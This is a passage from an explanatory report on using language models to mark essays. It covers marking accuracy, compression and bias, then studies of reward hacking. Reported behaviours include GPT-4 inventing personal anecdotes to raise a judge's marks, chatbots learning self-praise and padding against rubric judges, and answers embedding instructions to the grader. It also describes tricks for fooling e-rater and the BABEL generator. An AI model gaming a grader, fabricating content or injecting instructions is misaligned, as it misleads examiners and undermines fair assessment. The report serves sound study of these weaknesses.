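| Cambridge | 133, from exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172, from exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456, from coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Cambridge was the only university where the QWK was close to what the researchers would expect between two examiners. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) attributes this to the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right band, because a middling mark is usually about right. But it normally makes essays harder to rank, so it cannot explain why the rank correlation was also highest at Cambridge. Exam conditions may have helped, since every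 Cambridge student wrote in an exam hall.

The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the mark scheme they included, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to reason. They chose the best prompts using a fifth of the essays (153) and left those essays in the full analysis, so the results are probably slightly better than the same prompts would achieve on new essays. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same project, reports that the selection sample had about 50 essays per university. That would be nearly two-fifths of Cambridge's total, so the results for Cambridge may be more inflated.

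Corsi and colleagues also compared the models with a baseline that gives every essay the average mark for its university. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical error in marks and gives large errors more weight. The paper does not name the universities.

| University | Average mark for everyone | Best model and prompt | Worst model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | 5.84 | 10.94 |
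| B | 11.44 | 9.74 | 13.89 |
| C | 7.02 | 6.40 | 10.19 |

The best combinations reduced the squared error by only 17% to 29%, even though the researchers chose them using the same essays. The worst were less accurate than giving everyone the same mark. No prompt was best everywhere, so an exam body cannot safely reuse one that worked elsewhere.

The models agreed with each other much more closely than with the examiners. Every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, and at least two of the three chose the same band for over 99% of essays, though all three did so for only 56%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right. A second model may also be a poor check on gaming, because an essay that one model over-marks may do well with the others too. The models were also consistent over time. When the researchers had 100 essays re-marked over five days, the share of identical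 marks was 84% for GPT-5.4, 98% for Claude and 99% for Gemini.

### Marks drawn towards the middle

Examiners call a marker's habit of avoiding high and low marks "central tendency". In OpRaise, every model on average gave several marks less than examiners to an essay they marked at 75, and several marks more to one they marked at 50. Models and examiners agreed on average in the upper 50s to low 60s. The spread of the models' marks was between 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) and 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham) times that of the examiners' marks.

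In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words against seven criteria. According to their statistical model, an essay that the examiner marked at 50 would get about 66 from the software, and one marked at 80 would get about 67.

The examiners' mean mark was 66.1, and the models' means ranged from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above, depending on the prompt. On single essays, however, the models' marks ranged from 24 below the examiner's to 21 above. Marking the essays one after another in the same chat gave the highest averages and the narrowest spread. Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without the examiner's feedback, did not resolve the disagreement with the examiners. Only one examiner marked each essay, so some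 of the largest gaps may be due to examiner error.

*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) found the same pattern earlier. GPT-4 graded 60 master's essays in social science, and its grades had a narrower spread than human grades with each of the four prompts tested. Training on marked essays did not remove the pattern in Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). Gayed fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, then had it mark 12,100 other TOEFL essays that human raters had placed in a low, medium or high band. The model's agreement with the raters was respectable (QWK 0.70), but it placed 42% of the low essays in a higher band and 27% of the high essays in a lower one.

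Even a perfect grader would show some of this compression. Suppose two examiners' marks for the same essays correlate at 0.6. On the usual assumption that their errors are independent, 60% of the variance in either examiner's marks reflects quality and the rest is error. The marks of a grader that measured quality exactly would then have a standard deviation √0.6, or 0.77, times that of an examiner's marks. Claude's ratio of 0.82 at Nottingham may therefore not be a fault, but Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge is hard to explain this way.

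The choice of prompts may have added to the compression. If a model's marks correlate with examiners' marks at 0.65, rescaling them to minimise squared error leaves them with only 65% of the examiners' spread. Corsi and colleagues chose prompts by this kind of error, which favours marks close to the average. They tried to counteract the compression with prompts that described the usual distribution and warned that language models compress scores, but the best prompts still produced compressed marks.

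Sorting essays by the examiner's mark exaggerates the problem further. The essays with the lowest marks include some that the examiner marked too harshly, and any second marker will tend to mark those higher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The models marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Each essay had only one human score, so he tested for the exaggeration by repeating the analysis on ASAP, a collection of American school essays with two independent human marks. He sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the models' marks with the second rater's, so the first rater's errors could not create the pattern.

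Compression remained after this check on two of the four ASAP tasks, disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth, a long narrative. It is a real fault of some graders on some tasks, but the ENEM figures probably overstate it. Compression also affects any plan to send essays to review when human and AI marks differ widely, because many of the essays flagged would be very good or very bad ones.

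Compression can make gaming look less effective than it is. Suppose a stock phrase adds 2 marks with a grader whose marks are spread only 0.47 times as widely as the examiners'. If the exam body rescales the marks to match the examiners' spread, it divides every difference by 0.47, and the 2-mark gain becomes 4.3 marks.

### Strict models and strict marking of grammar

Two graders can rank essays similarly and still give very different marks. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 below it, a difference of 219 points on the same essays. On ASAP, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

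At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the ENEM essays would have passed with their human scores but failed with those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's average score using 100 human-marked essays. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. The correction also has to be repeated for each version of a model. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, which an exam body could mistake for a decline in the candidates' writing.

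The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, not from official ENEM examiners, so they may not match the official standard. This does not affect the differences between models. A grader that is equally strict with everyone gives no candidate an advantage, but it hides year-to-year changes in marks, which are one sign of gaming.

Strictness about one feature favours some candidates. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on three collections of essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked 6,482 essays by English learners on six traits, each from 1 to 5. With a short prompt that only named the traits, it scored grammar 1.04 marks lower than the human raters did and conventions, such as punctuation, 1.05 lower, but cohesion only 0.12 lower. On another collection of learners' essays, it scored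 language 0.50 lower than the human raters did but content 0.18 higher.

The prompts did not include the writers' age or first language. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may therefore have judged learners by the standard of an idealised native speaker. When the full mark scheme was added, the grammar penalty hardly changed (0.95) and the gap on cohesion grew to 0.55. In this collection, five essays were usually enough to detect such consistent strictness.

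Correcting the model's average grammar mark would be fair to the group as a whole, but it would not show whether the model takes off too many marks for each additional error. The difference between its grammar marks for careful and careless writers would show this. The number of marks it takes off per error determines how much a candidate gains from proofreading.

### First language

The TOEFL essays came from speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays per language. Within each band assigned by human raters, Gayed's model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On the five-point scale, the average gap was 0.21 for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model moved up 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of the European languages and 34% of those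 by speakers of the East Asian languages.

The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of these essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed offers two other explanations. The model may respond to habits of organisation or types of error associated with a writer's first language, which would be a bias. Or the European essays may really be better within each band, since each band covers several scores and the public data do not include the exact scores.

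His tables give some support to the second explanation. Ranking the 11 languages by the model's offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by the share of essays that human raters put in the high band, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. This fits the explanation because stronger groups should have more essays near the top of every band. But the effect looks too small to explain the whole gap. If each region's scores follow a bell curve, the band shares imply a gap of only about 0.1 in the medium band, against the 0.33 that Gayed found. Errors in the human ratings would raise the expected gap by an unknown amount. Exact human scores for the same essays would settle the question.

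### Do models over-mark short essays?

OpRaise measured how marks varied with length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, and how well the text connects its ideas. The models' marks had small but statistically significant links with all four, while the examiners' marks had almost none. Vocabulary had the strongest link with the combined AI mark, and Gemini and Claude contributed more to it than GPT-5.4.

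*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about length. Six GPT and Llama models marked essays from two ASAP tasks and from DREsS, a collection of essays by Korean and other learners of English. The paper reports that the models over-marked short or underdeveloped essays. They also took marks off good long essays for small errors that examiners tolerated.

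Their evidence for this is indirect. They found that models tended to mark poor essays too high and good ones too low, and that good essays were longer. They then read essays with large gaps between the human and model marks, and found that many of the over-marked ones were short, readable and on topic but thinly argued. They did not test whether short essays gained more than longer ones of the same quality. They concede in a footnote that they cannot use existing datasets to test their related idea, that examiners are more tolerant of small errors in well-developed essays.

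The two findings are compatible because OpRaise describes how models' marks change with length, while Mathew and colleagues describe the gap between models' and examiners' marks. A model can reward length and still over-mark short essays if examiners reward length more. Kucia and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 70B show both situations. Multiplying each correlation with length by the spread of the marks gives the approximate rise in marks for an essay one standard deviation longer.

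| Essays | Correlation with length: humans | Correlation with length: Llama | Rise in marks: humans | Rise in marks: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American school pupils) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.34–0.43 |
| DREsS (learners of English) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.15–0.18 |

The ranges reflect the two prompts. After adjusting for its general strictness, Llama over-marked short essays by American pupils but slightly under-marked short essays in ELLIPSE. This is mainly because human marks rose six times as much with length for the American pupils as in ELLIPSE. At the universities in OpRaise, examiners' marks were almost unrelated to length, so models would favour longer essays if their marks rose even slightly with length.

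The task therefore explains most of the apparent conflict, and compression explains less. If Llama's ASAP marks had been as widely spread as the human marks, the rise with length would have been 0.47, still well short of 0.72. The prompt changed the size of the gap but not its direction. The scale may also contribute, because an essay at the bottom of a six-point scale can only receive the right mark or one that is too high.

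The result may not hold even for all school essays. The two ASAP tasks that Mathew and colleagues used are the same two on which compression remained after Sunkavalli's check. Short or weak essays might not have gained on the other two tasks. In Mathew and colleagues' own results, the scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 were fairly close to the human raters' scores on the very weakest essays in one task.

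Kucia and colleagues interpret the model's lower correlation with length on ASAP 2.0 as a strength, and suggest that the model avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. Random error in the model's marks could produce a similar correlation. If the model's marks were related to length only through their imperfect agreement with the human marks, their correlation with length would be that of the human marks (0.71) multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of marks. The published QWKs and spreads imply that the correlation between the two sets was about 0.6, which gives 0.43, close to the observed 0.47.

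The same calculation gives about 0.2 for DREsS and 0.1 for ELLIPSE, well below the observed 0.39 and 0.33. On those essays, the human marks do not account for all of the link between Llama's marks and length. Errors in the human marks make all three estimates too low, so on ASAP 2.0 Llama may well have been less sensitive to length than the raters. For ELLIPSE, the errors would have to be very large to explain the gap.

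### Why a link with length is not a reward for padding

None of these studies shows that lengthening an essay gains a candidate marks, because students who write more may also have read more or planned better. OpRaise partly answers this objection, since better content should also have raised the examiners' marks, which were almost unrelated to length. Still, the models may have been responding to something else that long essays tend to have, such as more examples or a fuller account of the research.

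Changing one feature of an essay also changes others. One of OpRaise's measures of vocabulary range is the number of different words divided by the total. A candidate who repeats points lengthens the essay but lowers this ratio, and the effects on the mark could cancel out. Walsh and Ivan found that duplicating answers lowered their grader's scores, which no correlation between length and marks could have predicted.

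The students in OpRaise were also writing for human examiners, so the collection probably contains few essays padded to get a higher mark from a language model.

If these links are causal, they give a rough idea of how many marks a student could gain. Suppose the correlation between vocabulary range and AI marks is 0.2. Examiners' marks across the three universities had a standard deviation of about 10, and OpRaise found that the models' marks were more compressed, so their standard deviation would be about 5 to 8. A student who moved from average to the top sixth in vocabulary range would then gain 1 to 1.6 marks out of 100. Most students would have to work hard to improve their vocabulary that much, and the gain would change the degree class only of an essay already within a mark or two of a boundary.

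## What happens when answers are rewritten to please the grader

The experiments described so far tested changes that researchers had chosen in advance, such as repeating a list or switching to markdown. Repeatedly revising an answer to raise its mark can exploit weaknesses that nobody thought to test. It can also improve the answer, so an experiment on this kind of rewriting needs a judgement of quality separate from the grader's mark.

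### Five rounds of editing

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) put 23 human-written personal essays for college applications through five two-step rounds of editing.

1. A language model acting as judge marked the essay from 1 to 10 on style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation), gave an overall mark and wrote feedback.
2. The same model, acting as author under a different prompt, rewrote the essay to address the feedback.

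The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. They let each role see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. They recruited 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and gave them the same rubric. Three experts marked each essay, and no expert saw two essays from the same sequence.

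With GPT-3.5, the judge and the experts gave the original essays similar marks, but the judge marked the rewritten essays much higher than the experts did. In the last round, the experts' marks fell while the judge's stayed high. The experts' marks improved steadily only for conventions. On the other criteria, their marks stopped rising after one round or dropped in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues report the judge's marks in every round for two of the essays, one about leading a school choral-speaking team and one about happiness. The table shows the average mark across the five criteria in these samples, which list originality separately.

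| Version | Leadership essay, GPT-3.5 | Happiness essay, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Revision 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Revision 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Revision 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Revision 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Revision 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Most of the rise in marks came in the early revisions. GPT-3.5's third revision of the leadership essay was identical to the second, but its average mark was 0.6 lower, so the later rises and falls in the marks mean little.

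When the judge's feedback on the happiness essay called for personal examples, GPT-4 made up a lonely semester at college and then a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9 after the first story and to 10 after the second. A human marker who believed the stories might have rewarded them too, so the gain from inventing them wasn't necessarily due to a weakness peculiar to software.

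### What the judge had already seen

Pan and colleagues also had the same model mark the essays as an "offline" judge, which saw one essay at a time and had no record of earlier rounds. Its marks for the GPT-3.5 essays stayed close to the experts', so the inflation came from the editing conversation.

The marks given by the judge in the conversation clearly differed from the experts' when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. A simpler explanation is that a judge that has asked for more reflection gives credit when the next version supplies it. That would also inflate marks when the two histories differ in length, but with only 23 original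 essays, a real gap could have gone undetected there.

An exam grader normally marks a script once, with no record of earlier drafts, so it resembles the offline judge. The study is therefore weaker evidence of inflated exam marks than its main result suggests. It is better evidence about coursework revised in one long chat, where the marks candidates see could keep rising after the essay had stopped improving.

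GPT-4's marks were also higher than the experts' in the middle rounds, but the gap was smaller, and the experts' marks rose in the later rounds.

### Newer models

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), the largest follow-up, used research papers instead of student essays. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences and edited them in response, repeating this for ten rounds. The study compared three editing prompts with a baseline in which the model reviewed the unedited paper again.

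| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score fell | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% | 0.20 |
| No explicit limit or encouragement | 31% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% scored higher with no editing (first row), so the effect was real but small. It was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% scored higher after editing and 19% scored lower.

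Allowing the model to invent results did not help more, perhaps because the model rarely did so and mostly added detail about methods. Hatzel and colleagues also suggest that such additions may have made the papers inconsistent.

The same model wrote the reviews and the edits, using the same review prompt for both, an advantage a candidate might not have. Nobody reviewed the edited papers by hand, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing.

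Two other studies of research papers report gains. *APRES* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise the presentation of papers without changing the results, and the papers' predicted quality rose. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score of 35 rejected papers by human authors rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after revision based on LLM reviews. Some rejected papers were unlucky the first time, so part of that rise would probably have happened without revision.

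### Choosing the best of several drafts

A candidate can also gain without following feedback, by writing several drafts, having a model mark them and handing in the one with the highest mark. Each mark is the draft's quality plus the grader's error, so the draft with the highest mark tends to be both better than average and over-marked.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how the gain divides. If quality *Q* and error *E* are independent and both follow a bell curve,

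expected gain in quality = gain in mark × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

Suppose the quality of one candidate's drafts varies with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The marks then have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5, and 16/25 (64%) of any gain in marks comes from better quality.

| Number of drafts | Gain in mark | From quality | From error |
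|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

The candidate does hand in a better essay, but the mark overstates the improvement. Error makes up more of the gain when the drafts have the same content and differ only in wording. If the standard deviation in their quality is 1 mark, the highest-scoring of ten drafts gains 4.9 marks, of which 4.4 are grading error.

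An inflated mark carries over to the exam only if the exam body's grader makes the same error. A consistent bias towards certain phrases would carry over, unlike random variation between calls. In the OpRaise study of psychology essays, the models usually gave an essay the same mark when they graded it again, so little of their error was random. A candidate who used the same model and prompt as the exam body would keep most of the inflated mark.

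### When quality starts to fall

In this formula, quality always rises with the mark, but stronger optimisation can make quality fall. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised chatbot answers against the small models, either by choosing the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, as Goodhart's law would predict.

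For the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual output, α is the initial benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly that benefit shrinks. The score is highest at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, quality peaks when the chatbot's answer is the best of about 150, and a third of the gain is lost when it is the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

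A candidate who chooses among ten drafts reaches a *d* of only 1.2, compared with 3.2 for one who chooses among 60,000. At 1.2, quality is probably still rising, unless the grader is very poor. A model that trains against a grader for thousands of steps can reach a much higher *d*.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models and asked how the peak depends on the imitating model's training data. They found that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in that data and *K*, the square of *d*, is the amount of optimisation. Once *K* passes about ln *M*, further optimisation adds no quality and may reduce it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the limit on this gain by only about 15%.

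This matters for practice software trained on a small set of marked scripts. Pupils who tailor their writing to it would soon be raising their practice marks without improving their essays.

### How much of the gain was length

Reinforcement learning also shows which features an optimiser uses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots against reward models on three kinds of task. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

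| Task | Share of the gain within length bands |
|---|---|
| General questions | 2% |
| Conversations | 27% |
| Technical questions | 53% |

On general questions, nearly all the gain came from longer answers, which grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230. Attempts to limit length reduced the growth, but the answers still ended up longer than before training.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. On general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained chatbot 56% of the time, almost as often as with the full reward model (58%). These judges may have had a length bias of their own. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained chatbot won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer.

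The reward models in that study were trained on preferences and had no mark scheme, so an LLM grader with one might be harder to exploit.

### Habits that models learn from rubric graders

Developers now train chatbots on questions that each have a rubric, and an LLM judge decides which criteria each answer meets, much as an LLM grader applies a mark scheme. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a chatbot on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judge's decisions.

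As training went on, the chatbot began to earn credit for criteria it had previously missed. With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

The judges gave undeserved credit in three ways, each roughly equally often. They accepted one part of a multi-part requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related but different idea. An examiner would recognise all three in a vague answer. The mix was almost the same for both judges, so a better grader may make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

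Even accurate marking did not guarantee good answers. After a chatbot was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three checking models chose its answers over the original chatbot's 86% of the time when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original chatbot's answers 78% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, so adding material raised the score more than checking it did. Language models did all the checking, and each setup had only one training run.

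Using a language model to write a rubric can also weaken it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes poor answers that earned full reward under such rubrics, so exam bodies have reason to be careful about generating mark schemes this way.

Some chatbots learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) had a model regrade answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new prompt also asked for supporting quotations, which may have made the marking stricter in general and caused part of the drop.

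In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to find out which habits appear first. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (certain words, a set layout, a phrase of blessing, or self-praise). They trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

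On the instruction-following tasks, the chatbot began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116 of training, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Across the six cases, exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature already went with good answers. Such a feature earns the bonus as well as reward for the quality that comes with it. Exploitation did not emerge in two combinations, blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the set layout in the health answers, probably because the chatbot seldom produced these features by chance.

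Habits that were easier to produce also seemed to spread faster. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words every time but the layout only 66% of the time, and the layout spread more slowly. The habits also did damage. On a test of following instructions, the chatbot scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after learning to praise itself.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests whether a chatbot's habits also work on other graders. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family mark its answers to unfamiliar kinds of question. A wide gap between their marks suggests that the chatbot has learned to please the training judge in particular.

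Including instructions to the grader in an answer has also raised marks, and *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a risk for future exams.

### How candidates could optimise their answers

No known study follows real candidates as they learn to please an LLM grader. Candidates have far fewer marked answers to learn from than a chatbot in training, but they can read the mark scheme. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* notes that its model wrote essays to suit each public criterion of a national exam, and that students could in principle do the same.

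Coursework comes closest to the editing experiments, because a candidate at home can have a model mark as many drafts as they like. Starting a new chat for each draft would avoid the inflated marks that Pan and colleagues found and give a better idea of the final mark. The candidate may not need the exam body's own model, because the models in OpRaise agreed closely with each other. If the model also rewrites the essay, the candidate may be committing the separate offence of handing in a model's work.

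Practice software that shows marks lets pupils learn habits over a school year, but learning from ordinary essays is slow. Suppose a stock phrase adds 2 marks and a pupil's marks vary between essays with a standard deviation of 5. The pupil would need about 100 essays with the phrase and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the software lets pupils resubmit an essay, they can add the phrase and compare the two marks. With a grader as consistent as those in OpRaise, a handful of such comparisons would be enough.

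A coaching company could do this testing once and teach the result to thousands of candidates. The habit it taught would have to suit many questions, like the stock sentence in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. A gain as small as the one they found might not be worth one pupil's time to discover, but a company could spread the cost over all its customers. The habit might stop working if the exam body changed its model or prompt.

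In an exam hall, candidates have to rely on memorised habits, such as covering every possible point. As with Qwen3-4B, the habits that are easiest to reproduce are likely to spread fastest. Pupils and teachers are most likely to notice habits that usually go with good work, such as writing at length and using technical vocabulary, because essays that have these features already tend to get higher marks.

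## Attempts to fool essay-scoring engines, and the record of their use in real exams

Most research on language models as graders is a few years old, but people were trying to fool essay-scoring engines by 2001. Much of that history concerns e-rater, a feature-based engine built by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the TOEFL and the GRE graduate admissions test.

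### The e-rater challenge

Before ETS used e-rater on GRE essays, its researchers invited people to trick it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) gave writers a description of how the engine worked, including the cue words it looked for. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. The researchers asked for two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that e-rater would mark too high and one that it would mark too low, and received 63 essays. Two trained readers marked them all on the GRE's six-point scale without knowing what each writer had intended.

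ETS later published a summary of the results alongside those from a study of ordinary GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. The table shows how often two markers' scores were within one mark of each other.

| Essays | Two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 93% |
| Written to fool e-rater | 92% | 65% |

On ordinary essays, e-rater's marks agreed with a reader's almost as well as a second reader's did. That agreement did not predict its performance on the trick essays, where its marks correlated at only about 0.4 with either reader's, while the readers' marks correlated at 0.82 with each other.

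The writers were better at raising marks than at lowering them. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 got a higher mark from e-rater than from the readers. The gap was at least one point for 20 essays and at least two points for eight. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did so. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

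Some of these gaps may have had nothing to do with the tricks. The study of ordinary essays found that e-rater gave fewer very high and very low marks than people did, so it would tend to over-mark any deliberately bad essay. That tendency probably does not explain gaps of three marks on a six-point scale. However, the writers did not supply an honest version of each essay for comparison, so there is no way to measure exactly how much the tricks raised the marks.

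Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not mark accurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes exam. ETS added filters for off-topic essays and repeated words. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stumping e-rater* that later versions sent repetitive essays to human raters without a machine score.

### BABEL's nonsense essays

Les Perelman, a writing scholar and critic of automated scoring, wanted to show that a meaningless essay could score well. In 2014, he and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL generator over four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay full of long words. One such essay, quoted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." The program's essays received high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access.

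To test e-rater, the team paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE. Perelman submitted 38 essays, and every one scored at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen got the top score of 6, including one with the opening above. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. He had made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones. These figures don't show how much length contributed to the scores, because they don't include the lengths of the other 22 essays.

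A human marker would presumably have given these essays the lowest mark or a zero, so the engine overscored them by several marks out of 6. But the real GRE had a human rater, and the practice site did not. Candidates also cannot run a program like BABEL in an exam hall. Perelman accepts this but argues that they can still learn its two main techniques, padding and using memorised long words. BABEL is weak evidence for that, because its essays combine both techniques with complete nonsense.

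In 2018, ETS researchers responded with a flag to catch nonsense essays generated by the BABEL program. According to Perelman, these essays still often received high scores. A newer version of e-rater gave them mostly 4s on one GRE-style task and mostly 3s on the other. On what he believes was an exam for teachers, about 75% of 20,000 BABEL essays scored 5, and nearly all scored 5 on one of two tasks for learners of English. He thinks the flag solves a problem that does not exist, since it catches BABEL essays but misses students who pad their essays or memorise word lists.

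### Rarer words and simulated gaming

Candidates can replace ordinary words with rarer ones. Perelman describes a 2014 experiment in which Bejar and colleagues at ETS replaced 5% of the words in essays, or 10 words in a 200-word essay, with longer and less common ones. E-rater's scores rose only modestly. Perelman objects that 5% is very little. A candidate with a memorised list could use many more rare words, but would have to fit them into sentences that a human rater might also read. Neither this experiment nor BABEL shows how much a candidate would gain by replacing, say, 20% of the words in an otherwise sensible essay.

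In the same year, Higgins and Heilman simulated gaming to measure how susceptible scoring systems are to it. Simulation means an exam body doesn't have to wait for candidates to game the engine. It can change existing answers in the way a candidate might and see how far the scores rise, though this doesn't show how many candidates would use the strategy.

### What a human second mark prevents

ETS has answered its critics mainly by keeping human markers in the process. Under the "check score" arrangement ETS described in 2014, a human marker and e-rater both mark each GRE essay. If the two marks agree, the candidate gets the human mark. If they don't, a second human marks the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. Fooling e-rater can therefore trigger a second human marking, but e-rater's mark is never part of the candidate's score.

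Perelman quotes an ETS web page from 2020 that describes a different rule. If the human and machine marks closely agree, the candidate gets their average. If they do not, a second person marks the essay and the score is based on the two human marks. Suppose that "closely" means within one mark, and that padding raises e-rater's mark from 3 to 4 while the human rater still gives 3. The candidate now gets 3.5 instead of 3. If the padding raised e-rater's mark to 5, a second person would mark the essay and e-rater's mark would not count, so the candidate would gain more from the smaller increase.

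Human marking has limits too. ETS notes that researchers know little about how raters think, and that exams for admission or professional licensing therefore usually have more than one person mark each answer. A second human can catch gaming only if they do not reward the same padding or vocabulary as the software.

### Memorised essays on the GRE

The nearest thing to a sign of gaming in ETS's records is a gap in the scores of candidates from mainland China. ETS found that e-rater scored them, on average, more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. For most other groups the two averages were almost identical.

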